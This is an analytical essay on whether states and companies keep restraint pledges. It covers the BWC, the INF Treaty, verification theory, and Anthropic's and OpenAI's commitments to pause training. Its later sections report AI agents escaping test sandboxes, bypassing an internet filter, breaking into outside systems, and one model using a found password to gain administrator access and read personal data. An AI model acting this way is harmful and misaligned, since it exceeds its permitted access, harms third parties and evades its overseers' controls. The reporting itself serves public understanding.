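Article 5(3) has also been easy to keep. NATO can defend eastern Germany with German units, and foreign allies can base theirs in the west of the country. The failure of the broader assurance against enlargement made the article easier to keep. Once Poland had joined, the alliance's frontier lay hundreds of kilometres further east, and a NATO commander worried about Russia would rather have troops there than in eastern Germany.

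Germany controls its own territory and signed the treaty itself. But if Baker's assurance did cover Eastern Europe, he was offering to limit the choices of governments that were not part of the talks. Keeping such a promise would have meant turning down Poland, Hungary and the others each time they asked to join, and they had strong reasons to keep asking. Realists will reply that great powers often ignore the wishes of smaller ones, and that NATO listened to the Poles because Russia was too weak to retaliate.

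Realism accounts for most of these outcomes. The spoken assurance lost its force when Soviet power collapsed, and the 1997 troop pledge did so when keeping it became dangerous. Article 5(3) has survived, but this doesn't count against realism because there has so far been very little to gain from a breach. Germany's care over Rostock is slightly harder for realism to explain, since by 2024 Germany had little left to lose in its relations with Russia. But Germany still got its headquarters, so it gave up little.

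Institutionalists would expect the clear promise to outlast the vague one, as it did. Their usual explanation, reciprocity, fits poorly because Germany and Russia were hardly cooperating by 2024. A better institutionalist explanation is that Article 5(3) is part of a broader settlement. The same treaty confirmed Germany's borders and ended the four powers' rights over the country, so Germany has reason not to treat any part of the treaty as optional.

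Whether enlargement counts against institutionalism depends on whether Baker made a real promise about Eastern Europe in February 1990, which is disputed. If he did, NATO broke it openly while trying to build a long-term partnership with Russia, which institutionalists would not expect. If Kramer is right that he did not, NATO had no promise to break. The case would be more decisive if Gorbachev had obtained a written ban on new members, or if NATO had ever badly needed foreign combat troops in eastern Germany, but neither has happened.

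## The biological weapons ban and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles

The limits on foreign troops in eastern Germany are easy to check because barracks are hard to hide, but two other Cold War agreements covered weapons that were easier to conceal. Under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, states promised to give up biological weapons without agreeing to inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union and the United States inspected each other's missile bases and destroyed a whole class of missiles. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, after the right to inspect had lapsed and Russia had built a missile that the United States considered a violation.

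### A ban on purposes

Article I of the BWC lets a member hold a germ or toxin only if vaccine research, protection or some other peaceful purpose justifies both the kind and the amount. The treaty uses this rule, which lawyers call the *general-purpose criterion*, instead of a list of forbidden germs. A laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but not tonnes of dried spores, because vaccine research doesn't need that much. Botulinum toxin is one of the most poisonous substances known, but it is also a medicine for muscle spasms, so banning it outright would have harmed patients.

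A list would also have gone out of date. In August 2026 Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the current talks on the convention, mentioned recent reports that AI had helped design viruses not previously seen in nature, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The convention already forbids such a virus if a state makes it for use as a weapon.

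A ban that depends on purpose requires someone to judge that purpose, and the same steel tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to make that judgement. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, as the Soviet Union did before it. Members also exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and on unusual outbreaks. At least 117 of the nearly 190 members sent one in 2025, a record according to CBW Events (2025), but each government decides what to put in its report.

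Western governments accepted such a weak arrangement partly because they were giving up little. President Richard Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before the negotiations finished. The United States had nuclear weapons, and its officials doubted that biological weapons would be much use in battle.

### The Soviet programme

Soon after signing the ban, the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. It did make some, but it also ran laboratories and factories that turned anthrax, plague and other diseases into weapons. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said that one plant in Kazakhstan could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in about seven months of wartime operation.

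In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it without access to the site, and some respected Western scientists found the Soviet account plausible. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

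Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in breach of the convention, and in April he issued a decree to end it. In May he told a newspaper that military work had caused the deaths at Sverdlovsk. Russia agreed that September to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but it never opened its main military laboratories to them, and the visits gradually stopped in the mid-1990s. The US government still says that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

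Soviet leaders could expect to get away with breaching the biological weapons ban, because a biological weapons plant looked like a pharmaceutical one and no foreigner had a right to go inside. They also did not answer to voters or a free press. A power shift does not explain the breach, since the balance between the superpowers had hardly changed when the Soviet Union began to cheat, and its leaders needed biological weapons no more than when they signed.

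### Attempts to add verification

In 1995 members of the convention began to negotiate a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant sites and open them to visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks stopped. American officials objected that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would endanger the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. It was hard to satisfy both objections, because visits thorough enough to catch more cheats would also have exposed more secrets.

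Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the members set up a working group that can decide only by consensus. Guthrie (2025) reported that the group missed its December 2025 deadline and had to reconvene in 2026. By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of its report's text, formally or in informal meetings.

The talks are further from inspections than that figure suggests. CBW Events describes a proposal for another working group, open to every member, to discuss compliance and verification. Delegates have agreed on most of the topics it might cover, but not on whether any arrangement it discusses could be "legally binding", a phrase the United States has questioned. India wants any verification to apply equally to every member, while Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions.

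The last session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, and a conference of all members will consider the result in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process could implode if the delegates fail to agree. If they agree, the members will have a new forum for discussing verification, but they will still have no inspectors.

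### What inspectors learn besides compliance

The American political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that states find it easier to restrain themselves when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. A peaceful state can then build fortifications without alarming its neighbours, while an aggressor has to buy more mobile weapons, which gives its neighbours time to prepare. States can also ban offensive weapons without leaving anyone defenceless.

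The line between offensive and defensive weapons is often blurred in practice. Anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive, but Egypt used them to cover its attack on Israel in 1973. A peaceful state may also want offensive weapons to recover lost territory or to help an ally. Jervis still thought that many weapons were clearly offensive or defensive, and he counted nearly all weapons that depend on surprise as offensive. Work on biological defence is hard to classify because a scientist who studies how a germ spreads in order to design better masks also learns how to spread it.

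Even a clear difference is useful only if inspectors are allowed to look for it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why rivals seldom allow this. Fearon had asked why states go to war when a deal would leave both sides better off, and Coe and Vaynman applied the same question to the expense of an arms race. They argue that inspectors who can confirm that a base contains no banned missiles also learn how to attack the base, a problem they call the *transparency–security trade-off*. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why rivals fail to strike a deal, because a state can prove that it is not cheating by letting inspectors in.

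In their model, state B could arm and state A wants to be sure that it doesn't. In each round B can make a secret attempt to arm, which costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If the attempt fails, A still detects it with probability *τ*. B keeps the agreement if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

*S* is what the agreement saves A and B, which A can use to reward B for complying. *G* is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A caught and punished it. As before, *δ* is the weight that A and B put on the next round. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

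Suppose, for illustration, that each round is worth 1 and *δ* is 0.9, so the whole future is worth 10. An attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by 0.1 and succeeds one time in five. If they fight before B has its new weapons, A can expect 6 and B 2, so the agreement saves the other 2. With the weapons, B could expect 8, a gain of 6. The agreement then holds if *τ* is at least 0.43.

Suppose that A's spies and satellites would detect only 30 per cent of attempts. B has to admit inspectors to make up the difference, and the inspectors also learn things useful in a war. If this raises what A can expect from fighting to 6.5 and lowers what B can expect to 1.5, the agreement still saves 2. But B would now gain 6.5 from the new weapons instead of 6, and *τ* has to reach 0.49, which the inspectors may well achieve.

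But if the inspectors learn enough to raise A's figure to 7.5, the agreement fails at any rate of detection. A could then expect 6.75 (0.9 × 7.5) from attacking in the next round, and B could expect 2.78 from throwing the inspectors out and trying to arm. Adding 1 for the present round gives 10.53, more than the 10 available to share, so no division satisfies both. On these numbers, the agreement fails once inspections raise A's figure above about 6.9.

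The model also implies, surprisingly, that if inspections reveal only whether B is complying, some agreement is always possible, however quickly B could arm and however much it would gain. With near-perfect monitoring, A sees a breach at once and can respond as well as it could have without an agreement, so it risks nothing by signing. Coe and Vaynman report in an online appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm. But a state that has closed its own factories under an agreement may respond more slowly than one that never signed, and the model's conclusion about weapons that can be built quickly holds only if this doesn't happen.

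To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman searched the records of three periods of rivalry for evidence of how officials had judged their chances of detecting cheating and the risks of inspection. Together, these periods account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Iraqi agency that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected him. To confirm that the programmes had ended, inspectors needed access to that agency and to his palaces. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and American officials took this as evidence that it still had weapons to hide.

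The great powers of the 1920s and 1930s limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, and spies could see them under construction, so no inspections were necessary. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have kept track of them. Britain refused inspections because they would have shown how low its stocks of war materials had fallen, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

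Officials can blame verification for a failure that has other causes. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be willing to make a deal before it is useful to ask how to enforce it. The naval case partly answers this objection, since the same governments accepted limits on one kind of weapon while refusing them on others. Some of the British evidence also comes from confidential cabinet papers, whose writers had less need to make excuses than a diplomat speaking in public.

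### How the INF Treaty worked

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated twice over intermediate-range missiles, which lets Coe and Vaynman compare a failure with a success. The missiles were on mobile launchers that could move at night, so satellites could not keep count of them. In talks between 1980 and 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and other secrets.

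When talks resumed in 1985, the Americans designed narrower inspections. They asked for access to a single production plant and developed a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type, without revealing details of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders decided that their generals' secrecy did more to protect incompetence than military strength.

Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power in 1985, and he may have wanted an agreement enough to accept inspections that his predecessors would have refused. Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), according to New Books Network's summary, argues that changes of leadership can themselves make arms control possible. But the two sides were still arguing about inspections after they had agreed on what to ban, which suggests that the design of the inspections mattered too.

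The treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear and conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, a total of 2,692. Inspectors checked the initial declarations and watched the destruction. Each side could also make 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. Resident teams watched the gates of one missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

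The ban had no end date, but the right to inspect expired after 13 years, on 31 May 2001. Each side then had to rely on its own intelligence. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) interprets this limit as another way of managing the trade-off, because inspectors who stayed for decades would have kept learning more about bases and units outside the agreement.

### The 9M729 missile and the end of the treaty

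The United States says that Russia began flight tests of a new cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s. According to American intelligence, Russia first tested it from a fixed launcher at ranges well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher at ranges under 500 kilometres. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, so each kind of test could look legal on its own. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia denied this and put the missile's range at 480 kilometres.

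American intelligence agencies found the missile without inspectors, but they had trouble convincing anyone who could not see their evidence. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 but did not name the missile until 2017, partly to protect its sources. Russia displayed the missile's container and launcher in January 2019, but the United States stayed away because looking at a container does not reveal a missile's range. Russia also made its own accusations, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

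More than a decade passed between the first reported tests and the American withdrawal. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is typically reluctant to act on other states' breaches because it wants to preserve the arms control process. The delay fits that argument, although American officials also needed time to interpret the tests and then tried to persuade Russia to comply. During the delay, Russia could develop and deploy the missile while the United States still observed the ban.

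China gave the United States another reason to leave the treaty. China had never joined and had built a large arsenal of the missiles that the two signatories had given up. Admiral Harry Harris, then the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that China's force had more than 2,000 missiles, about 95 per cent of which would have violated the treaty had China been a member. China refused to join, so the promise the United States had made to Moscow limited American options in Asia, where Moscow could offer nothing in return.

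The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty had banned, using a version of the launcher that Russia had complained about.

### Russia's moratorium

In February 2019, the day after the United States announced its decision to leave the treaty, President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would develop intermediate-range missiles but would not deploy them in Europe or elsewhere until similar American weapons appeared there. This conditional non-deployment pledge was much weaker than the treaty because it left Russia free to design, build and test the missiles, so Russia would need little time to deploy them if it abandoned the pledge.

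NATO governments did not believe Russia's non-deployment pledge because they thought Russia had already deployed the 9M729. Russia said the pledge did not cover that missile because its range was too short. In October 2020 Putin offered to keep the 9M729 out of European Russia if NATO took matching steps, and he proposed mutual checks at Russian bases in Kaliningrad and American missile-defence sites in Europe. NATO did not take up the offer. The checks might have settled some doubts about launchers, but the two sides still disagreed about whether Russia was already in breach.

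On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry said that the conditions for the moratorium had disappeared and that Russia no longer considered itself bound by it. The ministry cited American launchers at exercises in Denmark, the Typhon missile system that the US Army had taken to the Philippines in April 2024 and left there, and the use of Typhon in Australia in July 2025. It also cited American plans to station long-range missiles in Germany from 2026.

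American forces had deployed weapons of the kind Putin described, so Russia could plausibly argue that its pledge, as worded, no longer applied. But the United States had placed the Typhon launchers in the Philippines mainly because of China. Their cruise missiles could reach the Chinese mainland from northern Luzon, while Vladivostok, the nearest large Russian city, is about 2,800 kilometres away and probably out of range. American competition with China, which had made no pledge, thus strained a pledge that Russia had directed at the United States.

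Russia also waited sixteen months after the Philippine deployment. Meanwhile, in November 2024, it fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Putin called the strike a test under combat conditions, which let Russia use the missile in war without admitting to deploying it. Ukraine's foreign minister confirmed in October 2025 that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine. Another senior Ukrainian official, unnamed, counted 23 launches since August, and one of the missiles had reportedly flown about 1,200 kilometres. If so, Russia's stated range of 480 kilometres was false.

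Realists can easily explain the moratorium. Russia maintained the pledge while it had few new missiles to deploy and gave it up once it had one ready for production. The American deployments may have been the reason for that decision or only the occasion for it. Russia alone decided when those deployments had gone too far, and the two governments had never agreed on a baseline for judging who had deployed first.

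### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe's work helps explain why states managed to inspect missiles but not biological weapons. They adapted a question from Jervis and asked how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, which they call *distinguishability*. It depends on what the technology looks like, how it is developed, where and how it is deployed, and how quickly a civilian version could be converted to military use. When distinguishability is low, a state needs more intrusive inspections to detect cheating.

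They call the other feature *integration*, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology may reveal other weapons, war plans and trade secrets, while inspecting one with few uses reveals little beyond the technology itself. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect arms control to be easiest for distinguishable technologies with few uses and hardest for widely used ones whose military and civilian versions look alike, a combination they call the "dead zone".

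They tested this on 24 technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons. Some changed character over time and were counted more than once, which gave 29 cases. Five were in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The Biological Weapons Convention was the only agreement they found covering any of these five.

The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies whose military and civilian versions became easier or harder to tell apart. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree to freeze their ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos and looked quite different from space rockets, and the two governments agreed on limits without inspections.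 Over the same years, military and civilian satellites became harder to tell apart. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. Bad relations alone cannot explain the difference, because the first round began to stall before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the thaw between the superpowers, and the same governments signed a new missile agreement while that round was under way.

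Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of the 1970s missile agreements to better satellite surveillance, while Vaynman and Volpe attribute it mainly to changes in the rockets themselves. The first explanation is a reason to invest in better sensors, and the second is a reason to make the military version of a technology look different from the civilian one.

Vaynman and Volpe's treatment of the Biological Weapons Convention is less convincing. They count it in favour of their theory because it lacks effective verification. But if both a missing agreement and a defective one confirm the theory, its prediction for the dead zone becomes hard to refute. They also left out technologies that are only components of weapons, such as microprocessors. AI chips are therefore outside the cases they tested, and any claim about where chips fall in the theory relies on analogy.

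| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | Pledge that others could check most easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | Low | High in the civilian economy, low in the armed forces | No use in war |
| Intermediate-range missiles | High | High in the armed forces, low in the civilian economy | No missiles of a given type |
| AI chips | Low for purpose, high for quantity | High and rising | A cap on quantity, whatever the purpose |
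| AI models | Very low | High and rising | No public release |

Pathogens belong in the dead zone mainly because military work on them is hard to distinguish from civilian work. Chemical weapons are similarly integrated, with a large civilian industry and few military uses, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for inspections, though industry helped to limit them. A chemical arsenal requires large amounts of particular ingredients that inspectors can trace. Germs multiply, so a state could destroy its stock before an inspection and regrow it from a small sample.

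Intermediate-range missiles have no close civilian equivalent, but armies use them for many purposes and keep them near other secrets, so the INF inspectors needed careful limits. The two dimensions don't account for the dispute over the 9M729, in which everyone agreed that the missile was a weapon but disagreed about whether the treaty permitted it.

The same AI chip can train a medical model or a military one, and an inspector at a data centre could expose the secrets of many customers. By Vaynman and Volpe's definitions, that puts AI chips in the dead zone. But few companies make the most advanced chips, and a large cluster needs a conspicuous building and a great deal of electricity. A state that cannot tell what a rival's chips are for may still be able to count them, for example as part of a verified limit on AI training.

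A cap on quantity would make it unnecessary to determine purpose, but it would also restrict civilians. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers could similarly have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, in the 1930s. Such a ban would have been easier to check than a ban on tanks, but farmers and hauliers would have had to do without tractors and lorries.

AI models are harder still to limit by agreement. A model is a set of files that its owner can copy, and its contents give little sign of what the owner will use it for. Converting a civilian model to military use may take no more than new instructions or some further training, and a rival that examined the model closely enough to rule out military use could learn how to build its own. Vaynman and Volpe expect these problems to defeat agreements on military AI, and suggest that states agree to limit observable uses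 of a technology instead of its possession. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model to the public, but not whether it is using the model internally. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that, under limits on use, others can respond to a breach only after the damage is done.

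## Promises by Anthropic and OpenAI to stop training

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, and it withdrew that promise in February 2026. Over the following months both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training anyway, each for a period it chose.

### The pledge of 2023

Anthropic made the promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and each level required certain protections against theft and misuse. If Anthropic's models were about to reach a new level, it would pause training or delay deployment until the required protections were ready, whatever its competitors were doing. The exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose reckless AI development was about to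 cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's models could help prevent.

The pledge gave Anthropic a commercial reason to work on safety, since without the required protections it could not build or sell its next model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within a year. There is no public record of Anthropic pausing training under the pledge. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied the third safety level, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard to exclude sophisticated thefts by insiders. The change may have been reasonable, but it showed that Anthropic could easily alter the pledge's terms without anyone else's permission.

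### Version 3.0 and the appendix on competitors

Anthropic replaced the pledge on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the old pledge as a promise to reduce the risk from Anthropic's own models to an acceptable level "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

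The difference is largest for AI that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model should be able to make a strong argument that even a leading state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work, test its models for dangerous goals and publish the results for outside review. Under the old policy, it would have had to stop further training if its protections were inadequate. Now it has to explain in a Risk Report, due every three to six months, why it thinks the benefits of continuing justify the risks. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

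Anthropic keeps part of the old promise in an appendix on competitors, where it commits to following the industry-wide recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The promise to delay therefore applies mainly where Anthropic is least likely to lose its position by delaying.

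| If Anthropic's safeguards fall behind and... | Policy of 2023 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| its rivals are meeting the recommended standard | Pause | Meet the standard too, which may require a delay |
| Anthropic is well ahead of its rivals | Pause | Delay |
| a close rival presses on without safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | No promise to pause |

Anthropic then revised the policy four more times in less than five months. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, keeps the sentence about not committing unilaterally but redefines some of the thresholds. Version 3.0 had set the threshold for automated research at a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Under Version 3.4, the threshold is met if the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost,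 or if AI progress has, plausibly because of automation, reached twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. If better algorithms and more computing power normally gave a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the pace would give an 81-fold improvement.

Anthropic may already be close to the second test. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to techtrenches.dev, a blog critical of Anthropic, METR found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. But the threshold concerns AI capabilities in general, so METR's finding does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic makes that judgement itself, and crossing the threshold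 would not oblige it to pause.

### Whether to revise a promise that will not be kept

Anthropic cited a collective action problem as its reason for the change. It argued that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do, so if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast development proceeds. The careful company also loses its ability to study the most advanced models and to influence policy. Anthropic thought that outside bodies with authority over all frontier developers would be the best way to apply its recommendations. The United States had no federal law giving any body that authority, so a pause would have bound only Anthropic.

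Any developer can plausibly argue that its own pause would only help the others. If they all reason this way, none of them pauses, even if all would prefer a general halt. The appendix is meant to solve this, but it requires Anthropic to be confident about what its rivals are doing, and they don't let Anthropic inspect their training. In June 2026, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did too, which techtrenches.dev called "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

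Revising the promise was still more honest than leaving it in place. If Anthropic's leaders had already decided not to stop while a competitor moved ahead, the old text misled anyone who relied on it. A legislator might have thought a law unnecessary because the company had promised to pause. Anthropic also made the change publicly and kept a dated list of versions, so critics could see what it had dropped.

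Anthropic's old pledge was supposed to matter most when the company would want to break it. Anthropic wrote in February, and repeated in July, that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others trained without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". It therefore withdrew the promise because it expected keeping it to become too burdensome. The withdrawal showed that nothing outside the company secured the long unilateral pause that others may have counted on.

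Promises of this kind can still be useful. The 2023 policy led Anthropic to define dangerous capabilities, test for them and build protections before it needed them. But the revision discredits the stronger claim that a company can bind itself to a long and costly pause through a document it can rewrite whenever it likes. OpenAI had also wanted a way out. In April 2025 it had added a clause to its own policy that let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

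### Pauses after security failures

OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 because its agents (models that act through other software) had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test in July. Kahn (2026) listed the two-week pause and new security controls in his newsletter on 18 August. The pause applied only to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, and only to work meant for deployment. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It began to roll out its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later, so the pause probably did not delay that release by much.

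OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, with a less definite end. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run on 20 September got past an internet filter and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a trained model.) It is unclear from this wording whether OpenAI was stopping all training of those models or only training in which they used tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

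OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards, a condition only OpenAI could judge. After Anthropic filed its share prospectus in late October, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz was already looking ahead to OpenAI's next models in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on his newsletter thezvi. OpenAI may have resumed work on them by then, or the pause may never have covered all of it, and readers could not tell which from OpenAI's announcement.

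Anthropic disclosed in its IPO prospectus that four of its models had escaped their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. An error in tests run with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. One model that could not complete its task found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system and read someone's personal data. Anthropic then suspended certain cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments.

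These pauses are some evidence that a company will stop dangerous work after something goes wrong. They are weaker evidence that it would keep a promise of restraint when doing so hurts its interests, because a company whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers has its own reasons to stop. It needs to find out what happened and avoid being sued, and a second break-in would be far harder to explain to customers.

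### Anthropic's delay of pretraining

Anthropic's postponement of its next model is a better test because, according to Amodei, it wasn't prompted by an incident or a credible fear of one. The company moved the start of pretraining from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would postpone pretraining further if necessary.

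Anthropic appears to have already disclosed the delay that Amodei announced on 30 November. In the public version of its prospectus, filed five weeks earlier, it listed among the risks to investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a frontier model "for more than a month", and gave protection against theft as the reason. It also warned that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Amodei's essay gave the model's alignment as a second reason for the delay.

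The prospectus makes the delay more credible, because a company can face legal claims for false statements in one. techtrenches.dev accepts this but points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough. Investors can therefore be fairly confident that the company changed its plans, but they cannot check whether it would have been ready to start in November.

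Much other work continued. On 19 September, a week after Amodei called for a slower pace across the industry, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering a launch to counter the momentum OpenAI had gained from GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. It did, however, hold back some newer models from general release. A company that delays pretraining can also still improve its existing models through reinforcement learning.

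Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the second group was roughly 2 per cent of its staff, though it may have been a larger share of its senior technical staff.

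Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", and it would be almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival. Mathur reported his estimate that American models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and a six-week delay would use up 12 to 23 per cent of that gap. These figures are upper limits, because a company can prepare its data and test its methods while it waits, then recover some of the time later. OpenAI's pauses would also have reduced what Anthropic lost relative to its closest rival.

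Anthropic also benefited from the delay. If a competitor or a foreign government stole a new model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it could get in a day what took Anthropic months to build. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, so it had good reason to strengthen them before training something more valuable. A purely selfish developer might have made the same choice, so the delay is limited evidence that Anthropic would sacrifice profit for public safety.

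### The 14-day wait

Amodei's essay included one continuing promise. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei described the rule as an experiment and a first step towards limits on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. (He wants a law that would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer.)

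The wait delays Anthropic's progress by much less than two weeks, because researchers can still use the previous model and lose only the extra help the new one would have given them. Anthropic can also use the new model immediately for research on alignment, security and safety, which is not always clearly distinct from capability research. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some respects and also more useful to customers.

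techtrenches.dev objects that Anthropic has not said who will check the wait or whether anyone will publish a record of how its staff use the new model. The company could meet much of this objection with measures it has already announced. It plans to log all critical development work, and it has begun to admit outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. An evaluator who saw the logs could count the days and question doubtful cases. The public would then have to rely on what Anthropic let the evaluator report. METR published its findings on the speed of AI progress, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

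### What the law adds

Some governments now require companies to follow their own published safety policies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law also forbids materially false statements about those risks and protects certain employees who report violations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also agree to write and follow a framework.

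SB 53 punishes a developer that secretly breaks its own framework, but it allows the developer to weaken the framework openly, as Anthropic did in February. A developer that makes a material change has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The penalty is also small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. thezvi gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes. Bad publicity or a complaint from employees protected by the law might concern the company more than the fine.

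The law does not necessarily cover every promise a company makes. Anthropic explained in a footnote to version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses the specific requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. Breaking a promise that appears only in the policy would therefore not automatically violate the company's legal duty to follow its compliance framework. A false claim to have delayed training could still break the law if it misled people about how the company managed catastrophic risk.

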